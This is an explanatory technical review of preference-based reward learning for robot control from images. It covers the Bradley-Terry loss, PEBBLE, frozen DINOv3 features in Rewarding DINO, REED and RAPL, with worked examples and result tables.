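# Reward models built on pretrained vision and language models for learning control from images

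## How a reward is learned from comparisons of images

In reinforcement learning, a robot or simulated agent acts, a program scores what it did, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. The score is the reward, and the learned rule that chooses the agent's actions is the policy. Writing the program that computes the reward is awkward for physical tasks, because a program that rewards an open door must detect whether the door is open. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lists instruments engineers have used, including accelerometers on doors, thermal cameras for pouring and motion capture for tracking objects. A written reward can also be wrong even when every sensor works. In one of the paper's runs, a simulated walker reached the maximum score on a standard benchmark while walking on one leg.

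People often recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. Instead of defining it, engineers can show a person two short videos of the agent, ask which is better, and fit a function, called the reward model, to many such answers. The reward model scores images, states or videos of behaviour, and the policy is trained to raise that score. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. They explain that fitting a reward model first, rather than training the policy directly on the answers, lets engineers use ordinary supervised learning for the reward model and test it on its own. It also lets the policy keep training on behaviour that nobody has rated.

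Collecting human answers to the comparisons takes the most effort. Models already trained on large collections of images and text can reduce the number of answers needed, but they introduce errors of their own.

### The loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method the form that most later work keeps:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and the system records what happens. At the start the policy is random, so the recordings show mostly flailing.
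2. A program cuts short clips from the recordings and picks pairs of them. In the 2017 experiments a clip lasted one to two seconds.
3. A person, the rater, watches each pair and chooses the better clip. The record of that choice is a preference label. The rater may also call a tie or abstain, and a pair on which the rater abstains never enters the data.
4. A supervised-learning step fits the reward model to all the labels collected so far.
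5. The policy trains on the reward model's scores and goes back to acting.

Labelling has to continue throughout training, because a better policy reaches situations that no earlier clip showed, and the reward model's scores there are extrapolations. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the labels at the beginning of training. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys that repeated the same moves.

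The choice of pairs matters too, since a label that the reward model already predicts adds little. A common approach is to train several reward models and send the rater the pairs on which they disagree most. Christiano and colleagues used three models and found that this method did worse than picking pairs at random on some tasks. Lee and colleagues mostly chose pairs for which the predicted preference was closest to even. Those pairs are also hard for a rater to judge, at least when the reward model's scores are roughly right.

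### From labels to a score

A label says only that one clip beat another. To turn labels into scores, nearly all this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from pairwise contests. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model's score at one moment, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the sums of those scores over clips A and B. The predicted probability that the rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}.$$

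Suppose the scores sum to 2 over clip A and to 1 over clip B. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the predicted probability that A is preferred is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert the gap between two players' scores into the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until these predictions agree with the labels. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss,

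$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A)\,\big],$$

averaged or summed over all labelled pairs, with $y = 1$ if the rater chose A, $y = 0$ for B and $y = \tfrac12$ for a tie. In the example, a label for A costs 0.31 and a label for B costs 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap $R_A - R_B$ is $P(A \succ B) - y$, which comes to −0.27 when the label agrees with the prediction and +0.73 when it contradicts it. A contradicting label therefore pulls on the scores almost three times as hard. This is useful when the label is right and costly when it is wrong.

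The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two summed rewards. Adding 5 to both sums doesn't change it, so the labels cannot determine the zero point of the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to a constant mean and spread before training the policy on them.

Raters also sometimes make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other, which the formula treats as almost impossible. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. The 10% rate is the same for all pairs, however hard they are to judge.

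The same mathematics applies to still images if each image is treated as a clip of one frame, so that the sum has one term. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) use it this way in *RL-VLM-F*. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses the same predicted preference and the same loss, with a pretrained model answering in place of the person. Single frames carry less information than clips, and in the 2017 robot experiments, matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons of single frames.

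### How many labels it takes

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari runs used 5,500 human labels each. Agents learned something on most games and matched ordinary training on some, but on Qbert the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Raters spent between half an hour and five hours per experiment. The researchers themselves taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no existing reward function, using 900 labels and less than an hour of their time.

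PEBBLE, the algorithm of Lee and colleagues, lowered these counts, and several later systems build on it. The 2017 method was on-policy, meaning that it learned only from behaviour the current policy had just produced, then discarded it. PEBBLE is off-policy, so it stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. The stored scores become outdated when the reward model changes, so PEBBLE rescores the entire store after each change. Before any labelling begins, the agent also explores with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first clips differ enough for a rater to compare.

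On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels performed as well as training on the true reward. A reimplementation of the 2017 method, even with up to 2,100 labels, performed worse than the same method trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also taught a hopping robot to backflip using 50 labels they provided themselves. The 2017 experiment used 900 labels, but its robot came from a different benchmark suite, so the difference is only a rough guide to how many labels PEBBLE saves.

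Most of the labels in the PEBBLE experiments came from a scripted teacher, a program that always picks the clip with the higher reward from the simulator. A scripted teacher is fast and free, and it lets researchers measure success exactly. It also makes no mistakes in applying that reward, so label counts from such experiments probably underestimate how many labels people would need to give. Its labels are only as good as the reward itself, so a teacher scripted from the benchmark's walking reward would have favored the one-legged walker.

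Many of the manipulation results in this field come from Meta-World (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm at a table, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or sweeping a cube into a hole. At each step the policy receives 39 numbers: the position of the gripper and how far it is open, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same readings from the step before, and the position of the goal. Every task has a hand-written reward between 0 and 10 and a separate test of success. PEBBLE needed far more labels here than for walking. Lee and colleagues set budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 labels for four of their six tasks, including closing a drawer and opening a window. The budgets for sweeping the cube and opening a drawer were 25,000 or 50,000 labels, which is more than anyone would ask a person to provide.

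Results on Meta-World may not be comparable across papers. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that the benchmark's maintainers had replaced the original rewards without documenting the change. The old reward for picking up and placing an object peaked at around 1,200, while the new one peaked at 10. One method for learning ten tasks at once succeeded 26% of the time with the old rewards and 74% with the new. A scripted teacher takes its labels from these rewards, so two experiments on the same task may have used labels based on different rewards.

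### Why images make it harder

Those 39 numbers include the position of the drawer handle. A camera image contains that position only implicitly, across thousands of pixels. A reward network that starts from random parameters has to use the same preference labels to learn both how to extract the handle's position from the pixels and that a handle further out is better.

Those labels carry very little information. Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that each comparison supplies at most one bit, so the 5,500 labels of an Atari run amount to less than 700 bytes. A single input to the Atari reward network, four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, contains 28,224 numbers. For the robotics tasks, where the reward model received positions and velocities directly, Christiano and colleagues could use a small network with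 two layers of 64 units. The Atari network needed four image-processing layers and several measures against overfitting. As expected, the Atari run used more labels than the robotics tasks, 5,500 compared with 700, but games and robots differ in too many other ways for that gap to measure how many extra labels images require.

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer comparison, running PEBBLE on the same tasks from state readings and from images, with 500 labels from a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. The image runs were then repeated with a reward network that also trained on the agent's unlabelled experience, learning to predict an encoding of the next frame from the current frame and action. The preference labels were then needed only to fit a linear layer on top. Each score below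 is the return as a fraction of that earned by a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over training.

| Task | States | Images | Images, with features from unlabelled experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Quadruped, walking | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

More labels barely helped the plain image version. On the walker it scored 0.06 with 50 labels and 0.11 with 1,000, while the version with learned features reached 0.28 with 50. On this task, then, the plain version mainly lacked usable features, and preference labels were a poor way to learn them. The kind of feature also mattered. Features trained only to match a frame with a randomly cropped and jittered copy of itself gave 0.24 on the walker with 500 labels. On the cheetah, scores stayed far below the state-based score with every kind of feature. Returns alone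 cannot show how much of such a shortfall comes from the reward model and how much from policy training. Wang and colleagues separate the two by giving the policy state readings and only the reward model images.

### Two roles for a pretrained model

Metcalf and colleagues got their features from the agent's own experience, but features can also come from a model pretrained on millions of other images. Such a model turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the image contains, and the reward model scores the embedding instead of the pixels. The pretrained model is called frozen if its weights stay fixed while the reward is learned, and fine-tuned if they are trained further. People still supply the labels when a pretrained model is used this way, but the hope is that they need to supply fewer, because the network no longer has to learn from the labels what a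 drawer looks like.

A pretrained model can also supply the labels. A vision-language model (VLM) is a model pretrained on images and text that can answer questions about images or compare images with text. Given two frames and a sentence describing the task, it can return a preference label or abstain, as a human rater would. Wang and colleagues used this method to train a reward model from images without human labels. However, every mistake the VLM makes goes into the training data alongside its correct labels.

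A system can use a pretrained model for features, for labels, for both or for neither. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, makes a similar distinction, describing pretrained models as serving as "representations, supervisors, or judges".

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) computes a reward without preference labels. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and the reward is the similarity between CLIP's embedding of the current image and its embedding of a sentence describing the task. Later experiments use this method as a baseline, and in experiments by Wang and colleagues it solved only the easiest of seven tasks, balancing a pole on a cart.

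Errors can therefore reach the policy from two sources, the rater and the pretrained model. A rater may misread a clip, get tired, or apply a different standard from the next rater. Christiano and colleagues suspected both slips and inconsistency between their contractors when human labels did worse than scripted ones. A VLM used as a labeller also gives wrong answers, more often when the two images are close in task progress, as Wang and colleagues found. A pretrained model used as a source of features can lose the distinction between two images. If a frozen model gives a closed drawer and a slightly open one the same embedding, the reward model must score them equally, so the predicted preference stays at 50% and no label on that pair can change it. A scripted teacher makes no mistakes, so experiments with one would not show how this loss combines with human error.

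## A small reward model on frozen image features: Rewarding DINO

*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward model on frozen image features for robot-arm tasks and tests how closely its scores follow a simulator's hand-written rewards. Training changes only the head, the part that turns the features into a score. The frozen network is DINOv3, an image model trained without human labels. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a version with 7 billion parameters gets strong results in object detection, segmentation and depth estimation with its weights frozen. *Rewarding DINO* uses a version with 21 million parameters to limit the compute needed for scoring during policy training.

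### From two images to a score

The model takes two images of the same moment, one of them from a camera on the gripper, and a sentence describing the task.

1. DINOv3 divides each 512-by-512 image into a 32-by-32 grid of patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers.
2. A learned projection, the same for every patch, cuts the 384 numbers to 4, which leaves 4,096 numbers per image.
3. A frozen text model turns the sentence into an embedding. From that embedding, a small network computes how much to stretch and shift the values in the head's first three layers, so that "open the drawer" and "close the drawer" can give the same images different scores.
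4. The head's layers, of 4,096, 512, 64 and 8 units, reduce everything to one score.

DINOv3 also produces a single summary vector for the whole image. Krack and colleagues left it out because most of these rewards depend on where things are, such as the gripper's distance from a handle, and the patch features keep that information.

A scripted teacher compares moments of the same task, and the head trains on these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry loss for single images, with the score gap divided by 2. Training excludes pairs with equal rewards. The data cover a simulated cube-picking task and 24 Meta-World+ tasks, which were chosen to include opposites, such as opening and closing a door, so that the model has to use the sentence. The 770 recorded runs contain 169,018 distinct moments, which yield more than 900 million possible pairs, and training drew 300 million of them.

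Recording varied behaviour was a large part of the difficulty, because random actions leave the arm hovering in one place and expert runs all look alike. Krack and colleagues recorded runs of repeated random actions, as well as expert runs that switched to random actions once the task was solved and back to expert actions when it came undone. *ReWiND* (2025) describes a similar design, a small transformer on frozen DINOv2 and text features, but trains it to predict progress through demonstration videos, some played backwards to imitate failure. Krack and colleagues object that a reward learned from demonstrations is undefined in states that the demonstrations never reach, where an untrained policy spends most of its time.

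### Results on new runs, a new task and a real robot

On new runs of the training tasks, the model correctly ordered more than 80% of pairs whose rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the task's range. These figures use the best camera and wording for each task, so they somewhat overstate typical accuracy. Accuracy dropped for larger gaps, which should be the easiest. Krack and colleagues attribute this to moments such as an object slipping from the gripper, when the reward drops sharply but the image barely changes. Rewording the instruction lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

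The only held-out task was closing a drawer, though the model had trained on opening one. Pairwise accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, which is about chance. Kendall's tau, which compares orderings within a run and equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation, fell from 0.82 to 0.47. On expert runs alone it fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72. Krack and colleagues attribute the poor results to the simulator's reward for this task, which is nearly always zero during random behaviour, so a model that gives graded scores disagrees with it. This explains the drop in tau better than the drop in accuracy. In the tests on training tasks, accuracy counted only pairs whose true rewards differed, and if the same rule applied here, a flat reward cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy. The expert runs suggest that some of what the model learned about drawers carried over, but one held-out task is weak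 evidence for generalisation.

Rewarding DINO trained its reward model on cube-picking in simulation, then used it to score recordings of successful picks on a real robot. The recordings had no true reward to compare the scores with, so the result is a plot of plausible-looking scores. Rewarding DINO did not score failed attempts on the real robot or train a policy on it.

Krack and colleagues did train policies in simulation, on eight of the tasks the reward model already knew. The policies received the usual Meta-World state readings instead of images. Their reward was the simulator's own success signal plus a bonus for each step equal to the change in the model's score, a technique called potential-based shaping. With $\phi$ for the score and $\gamma$ for the discount on future reward, the bonus for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ is

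$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s).$$

If we ignore the discount, a move that raises the score from 2 to 3 earns 1 and the move back earns −1, so a policy gains nothing by repeating the two moves. If $\phi$ depends only on the true state, the bonus cannot change which policy is best. A score computed from images does not meet that condition whenever something relevant is out of view, though Krack and colleagues note that their two cameras usually show the whole scene.

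Within a million steps, the success signal alone was enough for some tasks, such as closing a window. Most tasks needed either the simulator's detailed reward or the model's bonus, and none of the rewards was enough for the assembly task. The learned score is therefore good enough to guide exploration on familiar tasks when a reliable success signal is also available. Training a policy on the learned score alone is untested.

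### Why fewer parameters can mean fewer labels

If the head is linear and takes a single 384-number embedding $z$, the reward is $w \cdot z$, and training has to determine 384 weights. Each preference label gives the sign that $w \cdot (z_A - z_B)$ should have. Training the image network as well would mean adjusting 21 million weights. For linear rules, the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons might be enough. The parameter count is a looser guide for deep networks, which often generalise from far fewer examples than they have parameters.

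*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a linear head on frozen vision-language features can be enough for a strong reward model for image captions. However, higher accuracy on comparisons did not always lead to better choices among a model's own captions.

The head in Rewarding DINO is much larger than that. The connections between its 4,096-unit and 512-unit layers alone have 2.1 million weights. If the first layer takes in all 8,192 numbers from the two images, it adds another 33.6 million, making the head larger than the frozen network that supplies its input. The head's size doesn't matter with 300 million comparisons that need no human labeling, but it might with a few hundred human labels. The results show that frozen features contain most of the information a reward needs, but not how many labels they save, because Krack and colleagues did not vary the number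 of comparisons or train an image network from scratch for contrast.

Smaller experiments give some idea of the effect of freezing image features. Zhou and Biyik fine-tuned all of a pretrained ResNet18 image network at the start of reward learning, using 150 labels for that step, compared with 8 when the reward model received state readings. They then froze the image network and updated only the head. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) compares frozen and trainable features in its multi-task baselines. The two performed about equally well with 5 to 10 labels, and trainable features did better with more labels. Freezing therefore seems to make most sense when labels are scarce, though even then it may only match the performance of trainable features.

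This approach also depends on having the right features. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) compares frozen features, learned beforehand partly from people's interactions with a robot, with a reward network trained from scratch on each user's few preferences. For the robot's movements, the frozen features predicted preferences with 97% accuracy, compared with 57% for the network trained from scratch. For visual signals, the difference was much smaller, at 97% compared with 94%, and the network trained from scratch beat frozen features learned without any human input.

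### Images that the features cannot tell apart

Freezing the features fixes which differences between images the head can use cheaply. Take two images whose embeddings lie 0.01 apart, say a drawer just short of closed and a drawer fully closed, and suppose their rewards should differ by 1. A linear head changes the reward by at most the length of its weight vector times the distance between the embeddings:

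$$1 = |w \cdot (z_A - z_B)| \le \|w\| \times 0.01, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|w\| \ge 100.$$

If a shadow crosses the table and moves the embedding by 0.05, a reward model with weights of length 100 can shift its reward by up to 100 × 0.05 = 5, five times the difference between success and failure. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 5 means a 99.3% preference, so the model could be almost certain that a well-lit failure is better than a success in shadow.

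The reward changes by five only in the worst case, when the shadow moves the embedding exactly along the weight vector. A shift in a random direction among 384 dimensions would typically change the reward by about 0.26, but neither real shadows nor a policy trained to maximize reward move embeddings in random directions. Adding labeled pairs that differ only in lighting can train the head to ignore the lighting direction, provided that closing the drawer moves the embedding at least partly in some other direction. A nonlinear head has the same trade-off, with its steepest slope in place of the length of the weight vector.

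If the two embeddings are identical, the bound becomes $1 \le 0$, so no number of labels can separate them. The remaining options are to add another view, keep a memory of earlier frames, or change the features, for instance by fine-tuning them on human comparisons.

The slipping object in Krack and colleagues' tests seems to be a case where a tiny visual difference makes a large difference in reward. How common such cases are depends on the pretrained model. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, compared 14 frozen image models on 21 simulated manipulation tasks. In one set of experiments they fitted no head and rewarded the policy for producing images whose embeddings resembled those from one expert run. With MAE, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images, success was near zero in all three environments,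 because the embeddings of nearly every frame in one run were equally similar to those of every frame in another. R3M, which was built for robotics and did best when policies copied demonstrations, came second to last at 25%. Models that emphasise local detail also did badly, whereas Rewarding DINO relies on local patches. The difference may be that a fitted head, unlike a plain distance between embeddings, can pick out the patches that matter.

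*Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity for policies. Frozen CLIP features did much worse than frozen DINOv2 features, but the two performed alike once both were fine-tuned to the same degree.

### Whether the saving needs a foundation model

REED, from Metcalf and colleagues, learns features from the agent's own unlabelled experience and uses no outside images. The paper's headline claim is that REED makes 50 labels as effective as 500. With 50 labels on the walking quadruped, REED reached 83% of the performance of a policy trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE reached 38%. On the walker, also with 50 labels, REED reached 66% and PEBBLE 21%. Both methods received state readings, and their labels came from a scripted teacher that made no mistakes.

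The two REED figures also come from different versions of the method. The distillation version trains the network to match the encoding of the next state, while the contrastive version trains it to pick the true next state from a set of candidates.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED (distillation), 50 | REED (contrastive), 50 | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
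| Quadruped, walking | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

These values come from the paper's full results. Its summary table lists 0.31 for contrastive REED on the quadruped and lists the 0.83 under a competing method, apparently by mistake. Averaged over the three tasks, contrastive REED with 50 labels and PEBBLE with 500 both score 0.72, so REED matches PEBBLE on average with a tenth of the labels, though it scores lower on two of the three tasks.

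On image-based manipulation tasks, the conditions closest to Rewarding DINO, the reduction in labels needed varied widely. For opening a drawer, contrastive REED scored 0.60 with 2,500 labels, while plain PEBBLE needed 20,000 to reach the same score. For opening a window, REED scored 0.26 with 2,500 labels, against 0.23 for PEBBLE. No score for sweeping an object into a hole exceeded 0.12. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on Meta-World to consecutive observations that look too similar. With state readings, the distillation version of REED often collapsed on Meta-World and gave every state the same encoding, an extreme case of the identical-embedding problem.

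Wrong labels also reduced the benefit. When the scripted teacher answered 10% of the pairs wrongly, contrastive REED with 50 labels dropped from 0.83 to 0.49 on the quadruped, while PEBBLE stayed near 0.4. REED's lead shrank from 0.45 to 0.09 on the quadruped and from 0.41 to 0.22 on the walker. Scores varied considerably between runs, but these results don't support the paper's claim that the method helps most when labels are wrong. Good features increase the effect of each label, presumably including the wrong ones.

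Metcalf and colleagues kept updating their features as the agent learned. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a version closer to Rewarding DINO. Its encoder first learns from the robot's transitions, then stays frozen while separate heads learn the preferences of different user groups.

A reward model can also be pretrained on other tasks. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrained one on comparisons from ten Meta-World tasks, again with state readings. They used meta-learning, which searches for starting weights from which a few training steps on a new task's labels produce a good reward model. On six new tasks, they allowed 2,500 labels, compared with the 50,000 in PEBBLE's largest budget, and the policies solved almost all of the tasks. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from 2,500 labels. The comparisons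 for the ten earlier tasks were generated from known rewards. Without such rewards, somebody would have to provide those comparisons, and the method would reduce the total labeling only after it had been used on enough new tasks.

Hejna and Sadigh also tried the method with human raters, and the pretrained reward had a benefit that would not show up with scripted teachers. It drew the arm towards objects early on, so the clips differed visibly and people found them easier to compare. The pretrained reward could also hinder learning. For example, the arm can close a door by slamming into it, but the reward favoured grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better when a new task is very unlike the old ones.

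So it is possible to save many labels without a foundation model. A model like DINOv3 is convenient because its features exist before the robot has moved and before anyone has written a reward for a related task. It is unknown whether these features also save more labels than the alternatives, because no published experiment seems to compare all these sources of features on the same tasks with the same number of labels. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DINOv2 with encoders pretrained on demonstrations and with random starting weights, but for training policies, not reward models.

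*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the nearest controlled comparison for reward models, though it uses no foundation model and no images. Bobu, Liu and colleagues pretrained features in several ways, then fitted rewards to between 10 and 190 preference labels. Their own method pretrains features on people's judgments of which two of three robot motions are most alike. With 1,000 judgments, it gave the most accurate rewards in a small grid world and on a simulated arm. With 100 judgments on the arm, it did no better than chance unless the network had first trained on unlabelled motions. Features learned only by compressing and reconstructing the motions did fairly well in the grid world but badly on the arm. Features pretrained on 1,000 preference labels, whether from one simulated person or several, were often worse than random starting weights, probably because they had captured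 coincidental patterns in those people's preferences. In a study with ten real users, the similarity method still beat random features, but by a smaller margin.

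## Adapting image features to human preferences: RAPL

When frozen features barely distinguish two images, preference labels can be used to train the features instead of a head on top of them. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), which uses rankings of videos to train the image encoder. The reward then needs no further training, because it is the similarity between the robot's video and a video of preferred behaviour in the new embeddings.

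RAPL is meant for preferences about how a robot does a task, as well as whether it finishes. For example, someone may want a robot to clear a kitchen counter without going near the espresso machine. Features learned by classifying objects in photographs may encode the robot's distance from the machine only weakly.

### From rankings to features

1. The rater watches three videos and ranks them: A is best, then B, then C.
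2. RAPL takes the ranking as a statement about similarity, namely that B is more like A than C is. SIRL asks people about similarity directly, whereas RAPL infers it from preference.
3. The encoder embeds every frame, and a fixed formula turns the embeddings of two videos into a distance $d$.
4. Training adjusts the encoder until the distances agree with the rankings.

The loss has the Bradley-Terry form, with negative distances in place of summed rewards:

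$$P(\text{B is closer to A than C is}) = \frac{e^{-d(A,B)}}{e^{-d(A,B)} + e^{-d(A,C)}}.$$

Training raises this probability by moving B closer to A and C further from A. One ranking of three videos contains three pairwise preferences, so 20 rankings take the rater more work than 20 preference labels.

In the 2023 experiments, what Tian and colleagues call fine-tuning trained only the last layer of the network. They took ResNet-18, an image network trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and replaced its last layer with a new one that has about 16,400 weights and outputs 32 numbers. RAPL in this form can amplify a small difference in the frozen features, but recovering a difference those features have lost would require training deeper layers.

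### Matching frames by optimal transport

Two videos of the same task rarely run at the same speed, so comparing them frame by frame would penalise a robot for being slightly slow. RAPL instead measures the distance between videos with optimal transport, which matches the items in one set to those in another so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, the distance in centimetres that the robot has pushed a box. The preferred video has three frames, at 0, 5 and 10, and the robot's video has frames at 0, 4 and 10. Each frame has a third of its video's weight. The lowest-cost plan matches 0 with 0, 4 with 5 and 10 with 10, so the cost is (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3. If the robot never touches the box, its frames are all at 0 and the cost is (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5.

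Each robot frame's reward is minus its share of the cost. With $c$ for the distance between two embeddings and $\mu^*_{t,t'}$ for the weight that the cheapest plan moves between robot frame $t$ and preferred frame $t'$,

$$r_t = -\sum_{t'} c(z_t, z'_{t'})\,\mu^*_{t,t'}.$$

The robot that pushed the box earns rewards of 0, −1/3 and 0. In practice, RAPL solves a slightly smoothed version of the matching problem, which is faster to compute. It also needs preferred videos to match against. The simulated experiments used ten, and for each attempt RAPL chose the one that matched most closely.

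Earlier robot systems used this reward with other features. *See to Touch* (2023) notes that a robot running one frame late loses little reward, because neighbouring frames look alike.

However, the reward ignores the order of events. A robot whose frames run 10, 5, 0 still matches the preferred video perfectly. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, constructed a case in which visiting the subgoals in reverse earns the same reward as visiting them in the correct order. They then trained policies on ten Meta-World tasks, each from one demonstration whose speed changed partway through. With unadapted image features, the optimal transport reward produced 4% of the expert's return on average. Their own reward, which gives credit for a frame only to the extent that the robot has already covered the earlier frames in order, produced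 50%. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, try to fix the problem by building temporal order into the matching. Their reward reached 11% in the same test, because it assumes that the two videos run at similar speeds.

*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordered reward to produce preference labels from a few expert demonstrations, without a rater. Order probably matters less in RAPL's own tests, where the robot pushes objects that always start away from the goal. Liang and colleagues point out a different problem, which is that a distance between features can register lost progress when a robot has to back away to get a better grip.

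### Results with simulated raters

In the 2023 paper, a scripted teacher ranked all the videos. Tian and colleagues also chose them so that the videos' true rewards were spread roughly evenly, which probably gave the encoder more informative rankings than videos of a new policy's mostly poor attempts would have.

The first tests used a simple two-dimensional world in which an agent pushes objects to a goal. In one task it had to avoid a forbidden zone, and in the other it had to push two objects together instead of one at a time. RAPL succeeded about 80% of the time on the first task and 60% on the second, roughly matching policies trained on the true reward. Standard preference learning from the same rankings came fairly close.

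The gap was much wider with a simulated Franka arm pushing two objects together across a table. RAPL and the standard method used the same 150 rankings and trained only the last layer of the same network. Policies trained with RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, while those trained with any other learned reward succeeded at most about 10% of the time. With distracting objects added, the success rates were about 65% for RAPL and about 10% for the others. All the policies received the simulator's state, so only the reward depended on images.

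The table shows the rank correlation between each learned reward and the true reward over the course of a video, averaged over 100 videos. Every method except standard preference learning uses optimal transport. R3M and MVP are encoders pretrained on first-person videos of people's daily activities.

| Reward | Franka arm | Franka arm, with distractors | Kuka arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
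| Standard preference learning | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet features, not adapted | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| MVP | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MVP, trained further on task images | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The unadapted ImageNet features are the fairest comparison for RAPL, because they come from the same type of network and use the same reward formula. Without training on the rankings, these features produced a reward that was almost unrelated to the true reward. Training MVP on images of the task helped only a little, so exposure to such images cannot explain most of RAPL's advantage.

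The standard method's failure came from its reward, not from policy training. The policy earned steadily more of the learned reward while its true success rate stayed near zero. Heat maps suggest that the learned reward depended more on the arm and the background than on the objects.

RAPL needed far fewer rankings than the standard method. Its success rate was about 70% with 150 rankings, 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Doubling the standard method's rankings to 300 improved its performance slightly. Tian and colleagues reported that RAPL outperformed that version by 75%. They didn't define the percentage, but any plausible reading puts the standard method's success rate with 300 rankings at 40% or less, which is lower than RAPL's with 25.

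The features also transferred to a different robot. An encoder trained only on rankings of Franka videos provided the reward for training a Kuka arm. The resulting policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward, while the other learned rewards rarely produced a success. In the two-dimensional world, an encoder trained on videos of a short stick provided the reward for training a longer stick to push objects together. The longer stick succeeded 80% of the time, more than the short one, probably because it is better suited to the task.

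### Twenty rankings from a real rater

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, tested RAPL on a physical Franka arm with rankings from a real user. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, to hold a bag of crisps by the edge without crushing it, and to pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. The robot started with a policy trained to imitate 100 demonstrations per task, which included both good and bad ways of doing the task.

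The user ranked 20 sets of videos per task. RAPL learned from these, then ranked another 200 sets on its own. Direct preference optimisation then updated the policy from the 200 automatic rankings. This method makes preferred actions more probable and rejected ones less probable without a separate round of reinforcement learning. Collecting 200 rankings from a person had taken about a day per task.

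The user then judged the robot's behaviour in 15 arrangements of each task. The scores are the share judged good.

| Policy | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Bag | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Human rankings used directly | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Standard preference learning | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
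| Standard preference learning | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

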